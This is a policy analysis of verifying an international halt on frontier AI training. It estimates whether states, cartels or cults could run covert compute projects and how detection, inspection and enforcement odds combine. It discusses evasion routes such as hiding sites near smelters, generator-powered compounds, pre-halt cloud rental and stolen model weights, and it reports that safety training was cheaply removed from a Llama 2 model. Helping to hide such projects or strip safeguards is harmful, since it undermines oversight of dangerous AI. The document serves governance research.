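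Inspections could be less intrusive if possessing unmonitored chips were banned. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors at a base would only need to establish that it had no large group of AI chips. They could measure its power supply and look into rooms with heavy cooling, while the host covered unrelated equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets hosts protect secrets during a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at short notice if it suspects a site in another. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. The MIRI draft also creates another difficulty, because armed forces would have to move their own AI chips into monitored facilities.

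MIRI replies that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept inspections they would refuse today. In terms of the inequality, fear increases what a state can safely allow, because the alternative is worse than losing some military secrets. The Soviet Union made a large change of this kind in 1987 when, after decades of resisting foreign inspectors, it agreed to let Americans live beside a missile factory and check what came out of its gates. But those inspections covered only a few types of missile, not the rest of the Soviet armed forces.

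Governments that fear one undetected project could kill everyone also need more inspection before they can feel safe. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that either of two countries could still gain an advantage by exceeding their agreed limit. Greater fear might persuade them to set a lower limit without removing the reason to cheat on it.

MIRI's argument is most convincing if both leaders fear superintelligence and expect the agreement to last. A government has less reason to give up its secrets if it signs because it is behind in the race, or if it expects the deal to fail. Friedman cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At those odds, even a government that feared superintelligence might keep some hidden chips as insurance.

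Disagreement over the evidence would make these fears worse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts AI with nuclear missile launches, which radar stations can detect and both sides can recognize. Evidence of a covert AI project might consist of missing chips, unexplained heat from a building and an informant's story, and experts could disagree about all of it. A halt that depends on bombing violators needs an agreed procedure for resolving such doubts, including who may enter a military base, how quickly, and what happens if the host government refuses.

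## Judging whether criminal and other non-state groups could run a project

A criminal group doesn't have to deceive inspectors about declared chips, because it has signed no agreement and made no declarations. But it lacks the closed bases, compliant utilities and secrecy laws that protect a state project, and it has to hide from local police as well as foreign intelligence services.

The LessWrong reader who put the cartel argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the only way to bind cartels to a halt was to recognize them as something like states and let them join, which the reader considered a lot to ask. MIRI compared the problem to stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, where governments try to deny materials and know-how to groups that will never sign a treaty. To train a frontier model, a cartel would need money, chips, experts, and a protected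 place with enough power, all at once.

### Criminal revenue and the price of a frontier model

On price alone, the largest criminal organizations could afford a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, based on rents of around $2 per H100-hour. In 2010, the US government estimated that Mexican trafficking organizations took between $19 billion and $29 billion a year out of the United States. The research institute RAND put their gross revenue from drug exports to the country at about $6.6 billion. Both figures are old, and the gap between them shows how uncertain estimates of criminal finances are.

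Those totals cover many rival groups, so the case of Joaquín Guzmán, who led the Sinaloa cartel, is a better guide to what one organization can earn. In 2019, an American court ordered him to forfeit $12.6 billion, the prosecutors' estimate of his drug proceeds over roughly 25 years. That is about $500 million a year, which would pay for one Grok 4 training run a year if the cartel had no other expenses.

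The rental price also understates what a project would cost under a halt, because a hidden group would have to own its chips. At the MIRI draft's price, the 100,000 H100s in the running example would cost $3.1 billion. In Epoch AI's model, the full cost of a 100 MW data center with H100 servers, including the building, power and replacement of worn-out equipment, is about $1.1 billion a year, or $10.8 million per megawatt.

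Companies that follow the leaders spend much less. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. A large cartel could match those budgets. But both companies could learn from competitors at the frontier, which would have stopped under a halt. A cartel that followed them would get close to the best existing models but not beyond them.

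The leading AI companies spend far more than any cartel earns. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, by Epoch AI's account, which is more than the highest estimate of what all the Mexican cartels earn together. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which even these companies can't pay for out of profits. They depend on investors and lenders, but a cartel can't sell shares or issue bonds.

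A cartel also can't spend all its revenue on chips. It has to pay growers, smugglers, gunmen and corrupt officials, and its leaders want their share. Much of the rest is cash, which has to be laundered before a server supplier will take it. Suppose a cartel earned $3 billion a year and had 20 percent left to invest. The chips in the running example would take five years of that surplus, while 10,000 chips would take about six months. Most criminal groups could therefore afford the smaller project but not the larger one.

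### Where a criminal group could get chips

The reader expected cartels to pick up idle chips. Chips would be idle if a halt switched off data centers and left the hardware in place. But under the MIRI draft, chips would stay in legal use, so owners would have a reason to guard them and inspectors would notice if many went missing.

Theft could supply small numbers of chips. Nvidia's H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 10,000 chips means 1,250 servers. A thief who stole 50 servers at a time would have to succeed 25 times, and after the first few thefts, owners and police would be watching for the next. Buying from resellers is more promising, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. But those smugglers sold to companies that could use the chips openly there. A criminal buyer would also have to hide the chips after delivery, and every seller could earn a reward by reporting the sale.

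Before a halt, the easiest way for a group to get computing power would be to rent it. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax does all its research on cloud services, so a company can develop a competitive model without owning chips. A front company with a plausible business could do the same. A halt could close this route if it covered how renters use the hardware as well as who owns it. MIRI wants coalition members to verify how monitored chips are used, in part to stop outsiders from doing banned work on them remotely.

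A criminal group would therefore do best to rent chips before the halt begins and keep the model it trains on them. Once the halt is in force, a capable smuggling group could plausibly obtain a few hundred chips. To obtain ten thousand, it would need a protector or a serious failure of the registry. Nobody has tested either judgment.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved with money and scientists

The best-documented case of a wealthy private group trying to build advanced weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed at least 12 people. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites Japanese estimates that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. Its "ministry" of science and technology had over 300 members, including skilled scientists,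 which matches the number of researchers assumed in the running example. The cult's spokesman had a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

Aum could also buy computing hardware in bulk. According to Japanese press reports cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a computer company run by the cult paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years. At the MIRI draft's price, that would buy 9,600 H100s. The cult bought the computers and parts for an ordinary retail business, but such a business would be good cover for buying AI chips before governments began to track them.

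Aum's results were poor given its resources. It spent an estimated $30 million on chemical weapons and built a plant meant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but an accident shut the plant in 1994. The cult then tried and failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers. Its biological program produced large amounts of material that apparently harmed nobody. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, points to missing tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing the work. The program's head had done doctoral studies in virology but had little experience with bacteria. Bleek draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, which Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, collected over several years.

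Bad management made this worse. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame unchecked fantastical thinking, the limits of the cult's ideology, and capricious leaders. The cult took up and dropped projects quickly, and some members visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines. A group run like this would be unlikely to sustain the 12 years of research estimated for the running example.

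A cartel might be better managed. In 2010, Ecuadorian forces seized a 30-meter submarine that traffickers had built in the jungle, so criminals can hire engineers and finish a difficult project in secret. But more people know how to build boats than how to do AI research, and a drug submarine can pay for itself in one voyage, while AI research would earn a cartel nothing for years. Kidnapping experts would not solve the shortage of expertise, because a captor who doesn't understand the work can't tell slow progress from sabotage.

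Aum is a weaker guide to AI partly because the cult released biological material without knowing whether it worked, while an AI developer can test a model within minutes. Published code and weights also contain much of the skill that Aum lacked. The cult's biological failures resemble an attempt at original AI research. Its sarin attacks did kill people, but chemists had known of sarin since the 1930s, so using it is closer to using an existing model.

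The record on detection is worrying. Japanese authorities overlooked Aum's weapons work for more than five years, an expert told the Los Angeles Times (2001), while the cult used shell companies to buy ingredients. When neighbors complained in 1993 about a foul substance coming from one of its buildings, the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Only about a dozen insiders carried out the crimes, and ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on, so few people could have exposed the whole program.

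Ordinary policing did disrupt the cult once. Bleek recounts that police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990. Aum thought the arrests meant a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. This supports a low registration limit, because a limit of 16 chips gives police a reason to act against a group long before it has a dangerous number, even if most of the sites they find are harmless.

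### Making AI researchers hard to recruit

A halt would put many qualified people out of work at once. MIRI warns that even a few researchers who moved to countries outside the agreement could make projects there disproportionately capable. Its draft agreement would therefore make it illegal for citizens of member countries to fund, teach, supervise or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue would risk arrest.

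The draft also provides paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, so a criminal employer would have to pay more to hire them. Paying the 500 most important researchers $1 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, roughly the cost of one Grok 4 training run. Covering all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies would cost $5 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

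These measures should work better against cartels than against governments, because cartels can only pay or threaten people. Some people would still accept a cartel's offer. The draft's weak point is that a criminal group with stolen weights might need a handful of capable engineers rather than 300 researchers.

### What illegal cryptocurrency mines show about power and premises

Cryptocurrency miners also fill buildings with chips that run day and night. Where mining is illegal or the operators steal electricity, the sites give some idea of how large a hidden computing operation can grow.

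Most illegal cryptocurrency mines are small. Malaysia's national electricity company said that illegal miners at 13,827 premises had cost it about $1.1 billion between 2020 and August 2025, or about $80,000 per site. At 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 730,000 kilowatt-hours per site. If the average site ran for one to two years, it drew 42 to 83 kilowatts, which could have powered between 40 and 80 H100s. Grok 4's training took 310 million kilowatt-hours, according to Epoch AI, about as much as miners stole at 425 average sites.

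Some are much larger. In June 2021, police seized 7,000 mining machines in an abandoned factory in Tehran, Iran's capital. If each machine drew between 1.5 and 3 kilowatts, the site used about 10 to 20 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s or more, which is the size of the smaller project. For comparison, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment in November.

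People often discover hidden computers without looking for them. British police who raided an industrial unit near Birmingham in 2021 expected a cannabis farm because of the heat, wiring and frequent visitors, but found about 100 cryptocurrency mining machines. At a school in Massachusetts, an employee's 11 machines ran in a crawl space for about eight months before a colleague noticed the odd wiring. Such cases can't show how long the average site lasts, since nobody has dates for the sites that were never found. Many miners were also discovered because they stole power, whereas a better-funded group could pay for its electricity.

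The strongest evidence that illegal computing can survive a ban comes from China, which outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Using data on where miners connect from, University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share of world bitcoin mining fell to zero that July and returned to about 22 percent in September. At the network's power use then, that share was more than two gigawatts, over 20 times what the running example would draw. The figure is uncertain because miners can disguise their location, and the sudden rebound suggests that some had never stopped.

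However, those two gigawatts belonged to many separate operators. A miner can make money alone with ten machines, but 10,000 H100s are useful for training only if one group controls them. Local officials may also have tolerated mines that brought in income. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that a ban leaves many small violators, but weaker evidence that one of them could grow large.

Criminals have also built conspicuous sites where nobody would stop them. Online fraud gangs in Myanmar run large compounds near the Thai border under the protection of armed groups. Journalists and satellite analysts have tracked some of these compounds for years. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity to the area, and compounds switched to generators. A 10 MW data center could also run on generators, but it would burn about 65,000 liters of diesel a day, or two tanker trucks' worth. Foreign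 governments could see the deliveries, but they would then have to persuade or force whoever protected the site to act.

### Using models that already exist

A criminal group can do harm by running a frontier model that somebody else has trained, without training its own. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about half the memory of 16 H100s, so it fits in a site small enough to avoid registration under the MIRI draft. Using the model would also be legal, and renting the chips at today's prices would cost about $280,000 a year, a little over half the price of buying them.

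A stolen frontier model would cost more to run, but not prohibitively so. Companies don't publish the size of their best models. If one had five trillion weights, which is a high assumption, it would need about 63 H100s to hold the weights and perhaps 80 in practice, or $2.5 million worth of chips. Stealing the weights would be the difficult part, but a criminal group could buy them from the thief.

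Criminals already use AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Anthropic could ban the accounts because the model ran on chips it controlled, but nobody can cut off a group that runs its own copy. The safeguards developers train into a model also offer little protection once its weights are public. In 2023, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research removed these safeguards from one of Meta's smaller Llama 2 models for less than $200.

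Training a model to be more capable costs far more. Further training on the scale assumed earlier, a tenth of the Grok 4 run, would cost $70 million to $280 million at $2 per H100-hour. A group could spend much less to make a model better at one kind of fraud, which would be harmful but would not be progress toward superintelligence.

The capability of the models criminals can download depends on how far published models trail private ones. Epoch AI put the gap at about three months on average in late 2025, and it changes with every major release. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company six months behind, which is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's figure because Chinese companies publish many of their best weights.

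A halt could freeze this gap or let it close. At the yearly rates used earlier, fivefold for training compute and threefold for methods, the frontier advances 15-fold a year. Three months of that progress is worth a factor of about two:

15^(3/12) ≈ 2.0

If private companies stopped while developers of published models continued with training runs of the same size, better methods alone would close a three-month gap between them in about seven months at today's pace of improvement, or in two years at a third of that pace. Closing a six-month gap would take 15 months at today's pace, or four years at a third of it.

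A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow this, because it permits training runs as large as DeepSeek-R1's. So would any limit that applied only to a few leading companies. The MIRI draft would come closer to keeping the gap as it is, because it would limit developers to a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's compute or less and ban research into better methods. But no agreement can recall weights that people have already downloaded. These include the weights of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

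### Companies outside the agreement and groups with a protector

A company in a country that has not joined the halt is much better placed than a cartel. It can openly borrow money, advertise for staff and sign a contract for 100 MW of power. If the country already has a large AI data center, the company could legally have as much compute as the project in the running example on the first day. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join.

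The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to the others, and would ban imports of AI services developed there. If a project still seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the project's hardware. MIRI acknowledges that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years. That seems reasonable if outsiders start with few chips, though cooperation with a member state would shorten the time. A government that had signed could secretly move its research to a foreign company, whose work would then effectively be a state project.

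State protection can also supply what a criminal group lacks. American investigators blamed hackers working for North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the MIRI draft's price, the stolen money would pay for 48,000 H100s if the hackers could find a seller. North Korea also shelters the hackers from arrest. An assessor should count groups like this as state projects and assume the longer detection lags that state secrecy allows.

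### Which aims are within reach

The table applies these estimates to an independent criminal group under a halt that tracks chips and monitors rented ones. The costs are for H100s at the MIRI draft's price and leave out buildings, power and staff.

| Aim | H100s needed | Cost of chips | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or adapt a published model | up to 16 | up to $500,000 | feasible, and hard to prevent |
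| Run a stolen frontier model | about 80 | $2.5 million | feasible if the weights leak |
| Improve a stolen model substantially | 10,000 for 5 to 19 months | $310 million | unlikely without a protector |
| Repeat the Grok 4 run | 100,000 for about 5 months | $3.1 billion | out of reach |
| Develop something beyond the frontier | 100,000 for about 12 years | $3.1 billion plus replacements | out of reach |

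The cartel argument concerns the last row, where a group could not get the chips and experts even if it could raise the money. The first two rows describe a real but different danger, since a gang using a published model for extortion does not threaten the purpose of the halt.

A leak of a model that could do AI research by itself would change the assessment most. The model would partly replace the experts the group lacks. The group would still be short of chips, but better methods would gradually ease that shortage. If a halt began after such models existed, its enforcers would have to treat the theft of one as an emergency, even if the thieves had only a few hundred chips.

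Governments could test how much a small group might achieve. MIRI discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to the number of chips a hidden team would probably have. It has mixed feelings about the idea because the supervised team might itself create something dangerous. That objection is weaker for a test that uses published weights and a few dozen chips, because anyone could already run one at home.

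## Combining the signs into a chance of detection in time

Missing chips, an unusual building, electricity records, an informant or a foreign intelligence service might each expose a covert project, though none is certain to. An assessor has to combine these into a single estimate of the chance that other governments find the project early enough to stop it. The arithmetic is simple, but an assessor who treats related methods as independent will overstate this chance.

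### Methods that fail together

If the methods are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The project then stays hidden only if every method misses it:

chance of detection = 1 − (miss rate 1 × miss rate 2 × miss rate 3 × …)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that satellites have a 60 percent chance of finding the project in the running example, electricity records 60 percent, a count of missing chips 50 percent and insiders 30 percent. Together they give:

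1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94, or 94 percent

But a location beside a smelter would weaken the first two methods together. If it cut each of those chances to 10 percent, the result would be:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.72, or 72 percent

The project's chance of escaping has risen from 6 to 28 percent.

An assessor makes the same error by using average success rates without knowing how well a particular government hides its projects. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless and half are well hidden. Any one method finds a careless project 90 percent of the time and a well-hidden one 10 percent of the time, so each method works half the time on average.

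| Number of methods | Chance of detection if methods were independent | Actual chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

Adding methods helps less than the formula suggests because the extra ones mostly find careless projects that other methods would have found anyway.

A practical remedy is to group methods by what would defeat them and give each group a single probability. A host government could falsify its chip declaration, customs records and electricity accounts with one order, so these belong in one group. Foreign suppliers' sales records and other countries' intelligence services are outside that government's control, so they should get separate estimates.

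RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "largely independent" layers of verification, any of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three use technology: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Devices fitted to declared chips can't measure chips at undeclared sites, so a search for hidden sites relies mainly on the last three. A government that frightens its staff into silence weakens all three of these, so they are not fully independent.

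### False alarms

A method that rarely misses a hidden site can still produce mostly false leads. Suppose there is one hidden site among 1,000 candidates, and a method flags 90 percent of hidden sites but also 5 percent of innocent ones. It will flag the hidden site with 90 percent probability, along with about 50 innocent ones. The chance that any one flagged site is guilty is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 0.018, or about 2 percent

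If a second, independent method with the same error rates flags the same site, the chance rises to about 25 percent. A third such flag raises it to about 85 percent.

| Flags required | Innocent sites that meet the requirement | Chance that a site meeting it is guilty | Chance that the hidden site meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 85% | 73% |

Stricter requirements implicate fewer innocent sites but miss more hidden ones. They also work only if the methods make different mistakes. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of electricity, so it may trigger both a satellite flag and a power flag. If the second method flagged half of the 50 innocent sites that the first had flagged, a site with two flags would have only a 3 percent chance of being a hidden AI site.

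The example also assumes that a hidden site exists. If there were only a 10 percent chance of that, a site with three independent flags would have just a 37 percent chance of being the hidden one. The chance also falls as the number of candidates grows. A project with 10,000 efficient chips could resemble tens of thousands of ordinary buildings, and with 30,000 candidates, a site with three flags would have only a 16 percent chance of being the hidden one.

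### When to demand an inspection

Two flags are a sensible trigger for a challenge inspection in this example. Inspectors would visit three or four sites, and most visits would clear the owner. If one flag were enough, they would have to visit about 51 sites, which would take nearly three years at the American-Russian rate of 18 inspections a year. Waiting for three flags would miss about a quarter of hidden sites.

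Most inspections would find nothing, so a treaty should treat them as routine. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would instead require 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule suits AI better, since a hidden team could remove its chips during a long debate.

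In 1998, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors got in the following May and found a largely empty network of tunnels. The visit resolved a suspicion that might otherwise have grown, but a nine-month wait would be far too long for inspecting a suspected data center.

A refusal is also evidence. RAND's working paper suggests that states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, or define the refusal itself as a breach. How much an assessor learns from a refusal depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose a guilty government would turn inspectors away 90 percent of the time, and an innocent one with military secrets 30 percent of the time. For a site with two flags, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt from 25 to about 50 percent. That would justify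 more pressure but would be weak grounds for an attack.

### How delay increases the chance of discovery

Even a high chance of detection is useless if the discovery comes after the project has finished. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, then:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)^years

If the chance of detection is 30 percent a year, a project has a 70 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and about a 12 percent chance of staying hidden for six. A project with a tenth of a leading company's research compute would work about six times more slowly, so it would need about six years to do what the company could do in one.

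| Yearly chance of discovery | Hidden for 1 year | Hidden for 2 years | Hidden for 6 years | Hidden for 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 54% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 12% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Slowing a project helps even when detection is weak, because each extra year gives the searchers another chance. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent a year, stretching the work from one year to six raises the total chance from 5 to 26 percent. If it is 60 percent a year, most projects would be discovered in the first year, and a slow one would almost certainly be discovered before it finished.

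The six nuclear cases described earlier had a median detection lag of about two and a half years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of detection of about 24 percent. A yearly chance of 30 percent is therefore plausible for a large state project, but probably somewhat optimistic, since the true median lag is probably longer.

With a 30 percent chance of detection each year, the project in the running example would be very unlikely to complete its 12 years of research in secret. The smaller project, with 10,000 chips and stolen frontier weights, needs only 5 to 19 months to improve its model. Its chance of staying hidden that long is between 57 and 86 percent, and would still be between 23 and 68 percent if the yearly chance of detection were 60 percent. Inspectors can't count on such a project running long enough to be detected, because most of the work was done before it started.

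Assuming a constant rate also ignores uncertainty about the rate itself. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance of detection is equally likely to be 5 or 55 percent. The average is 30 percent, but the chance of a project staying hidden for six years is 37 percent, three times the figure in the table. A project that survived those six years would almost certainly be one with a 5 percent yearly chance of detection, so several years without a detection should not reassure the assessor much about the next.

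Other governments also need time to act. The exile group announced its findings about Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006. Israel acted faster, bombing the al-Kibar reactor about six months after obtaining photographs from inside it. If a covert project takes six years and the response takes two, searchers must find the project in its first four years. With a 30 percent chance of detection each year, the chance that they fail is 24 percent, twice what it would be if governments could respond at once.

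### Why published judgments disagree

Five groups have published overall judgments that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict disappears once an assessor looks at what each one assumes.

| Group | Judgment | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | frightened leaders could set up effective verification | governments accept very intrusive inspections |
| AI Futures Project | less than a 10 percent chance that the covert project in its scenario succeeds | the hidden team is far behind in compute |
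| Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory | hidden sites are the first thing verification will fail to cover | dangerous projects need fewer chips over time |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, RAND | states could become confident after more research | violations use thousands of chips for months |
| Harack and colleagues, Oxford | rules for data centers are not verifiable today but could be in five years | states protect their secrets and small sites matter |

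The AI Futures Project's 10 percent estimate is the chance that a project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win. A 50 percent chance of staying hidden and a 15 percent chance of being fast enough would give 7.5 percent, so the estimate doesn't require good detection, but it depends heavily on the hidden team being slow. If starting with an AI system that could do research by itself raised the team's chance of being fast enough to 60 percent, the combined chance would be 30 percent.

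Koopmanschap and Barten consider how large a site inspectors could miss, but not how long a covert project would need. Their conclusion that inspectors might miss 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents is therefore compatible with the AI Futures Project's low estimate of such a project's chance of success.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that training across many sites would lose little efficiency, that methods would improve rapidly, that armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. Rahman's simulation suggests the first assumption is too pessimistic for networks of 16-chip sites, though it is reasonable for a few medium-sized sites.

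They propose fitting data centers with special verification hardware and building a shared facility, trusted by both sides, to check computations without exposing secrets. Neither exists yet, so they expect verification to take years of preparation. MIRI thinks governments could start sooner because they could switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify. The two groups disagree mainly about what states would tolerate.

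That preparation would mainly help with declared data centers. Harack and colleagues find that monitoring a country without its cooperation can reveal the broad features of its computing, such as its investments in chips and power, but little about what the computers are doing. RAND's researchers are more hopeful, but they acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have not been built or thoroughly tested. Anyone assessing a halt that starts next year should give those technologies little weight and rely mainly on chip records, informants and intelligence services.

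### Arnold's doubts about observing progress

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence without a halt to AI development, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals would therefore need to know how close it was to superintelligence.

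In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states could detect a rival's progress in time. Counting chips and data centers can miss better algorithms, as when DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. A breakthrough might come too fast for rivals to react. Many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch. Spying might also raise tensions, since a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

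A halt that bans unregistered chips removes part of the first problem, because possession alone proves a violation. Inspectors would still need to know how far the project had progressed before deciding how urgently to act, and they could not learn that from chip counts. A halt also leaves fewer legal laboratories to watch, but it does not address sudden breakthroughs and may require more spying.

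In Arnold's example of a false alarm, a government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud service. Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to do so. Inspections under a halt could clear up false alarms like Arnold's, but they would help prevent early attacks only if both governments believed an inspection would come first.

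### From a suspicion to a response

A government that discovers a covert project has to persuade other governments before they will support sanctions or inspections. In 1962, the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A photograph of a data hall would be much less persuasive, and the best evidence might come from an informant whom the government couldn't expose.

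Friedman points out that even a system designed to work without trust needs trusted inspectors, standards of evidence and bodies to settle disputes. The parties should agree on these before anyone makes an accusation. For example, they could specify how large a gap in the chip records justifies an inspection, and let a technical panel see secret evidence without publishing it. RAND's working paper also recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make a rash decision less likely but slow the response.

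Sanctions are the usual next step if an inspection confirms a violation or the host refuses to allow an inspection. They take a long time to work, and a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant might accept years of economic loss. Cutting off replacement chips would be more useful because it would directly slow the project.

Sabotage can also delay a covert project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A covert AI team would find 1,000 servers much harder to replace if inspectors controlled new production, though it could keep copies of its model elsewhere.

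Attacking the building is the last resort. According to AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centers in remote places so that strikes would kill fewer civilians, but a covert project would have no reason to follow that advice. Bombing can also push a program further into secrecy. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secret enrichment work that inspectors uncovered only ten years later, though historians disagree about how much the attack caused it.

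The evidence needed for an attack depends on the harm from each possible mistake. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting if:

chance of guilt > harm of a wrongful attack ÷ (harm of a wrongful attack + harm of ignoring a real project)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If ignoring a real project is 99 times worse than attacking an innocent site, the threshold is 1 percent, and a single flag in the earlier example would be enough to justify an attack. A government that followed this rule would bomb about 50 innocent sites to hit one guilty one. Leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everyone could reason this way, so the fear that makes them willing to enforce a halt also makes false alarms more dangerous.

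The calculation leaves out inspection, which is usually much less harmful than either mistake. It also counts only the immediate harm of an attack, although a strike on a nuclear-armed rival could start a war. In 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, largely because of a soil sample said to contain a chemical used to make nerve agents. Outside experts later found little to support the accusation. Sudan, unlike China or the United States, couldn't retaliate in kind.

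### Whether the threat would deter a government

Setting aside the cost of the project itself, cheating pays if:

chance of success × gain > chance of detection × chance of punishment × loss

Suppose a covert project has a 10 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of detection, and that other governments would punish half of the projects they detected. A government would then expect to gain from cheating unless the punishment did at least a third as much harm as success would do good for it. Ordinary sanctions might be too weak to deter a government that hoped to dominate the world, but a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would see little benefit in success.

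A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan objected that China would benefit from cheating even with less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated. The objection is stronger if the worst consequence of discovery is that both countries return to the race. Cheating would then gain China time and hidden chips, while risking only a return to the situation it was in before the deal.

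MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that threats of sabotage alone would work as a deterrent. It argues that the forbidden level of AI development is unclear and hard to monitor, that sabotage may not stop progress, and that the huge stakes and uncertainty make each side's calculations unstable. A halt with a published limit on chips would largely clarify what is forbidden, and a ban on new chips outside monitored sites would make sabotage more effective, but neither would lower the stakes.

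Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into lasting dominance. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and that the right measures could make those threats less dangerous. That is a good reason to plan for such threats, but a government that expects them can still doubt that its rivals would attack.

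The nuclear record gives would-be cheaters some grounds for that doubt. Outsiders identified Israel's reactor and North Korea's enrichment hall within about two years, yet both countries kept their weapons programs. Among the six nuclear cases, only Syria lost its plant to an attack soon after another government identified it. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but don't specify the response to it. A government considering a covert project would look closely at that response, including whether its rivals would rather expose the project or quietly start their own.

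## Comparing a halt that is partly evaded with no halt

A halt can be worth having even if a covert project has a good chance of escaping discovery. Without a halt, several companies and at least two governments would go on developing AI legally and as fast as they could. Assessing a halt therefore means comparing the danger of a few hidden projects with the danger of that competition.

### The comparison in numbers

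The simplest version covers a fixed period, here ten years, and counts only catastrophes caused by ASI:

risk without a halt = chance that open competition produces ASI × chance that this ends in catastrophe

risk with a halt = chance that a covert project produces ASI × chance that this ends in catastrophe

A slower covert project is less likely to produce ASI, because it is less likely to finish within ten years and searchers have more time to find it. The table applies the formulas to four illustrative cases.

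| Assessor's view | Open competition: chance of ASI × chance of catastrophe | Risk without a halt | Covert projects: chance of ASI × chance of catastrophe | Risk with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open competition is dangerous and secrecy is worse | 90% × 50% | 45% | 10% × 80% | 8% |
| B. Open competition is fairly safe but secrecy is very dangerous | 90% × 5% | 4.5% | 10% × 80% | 8% |
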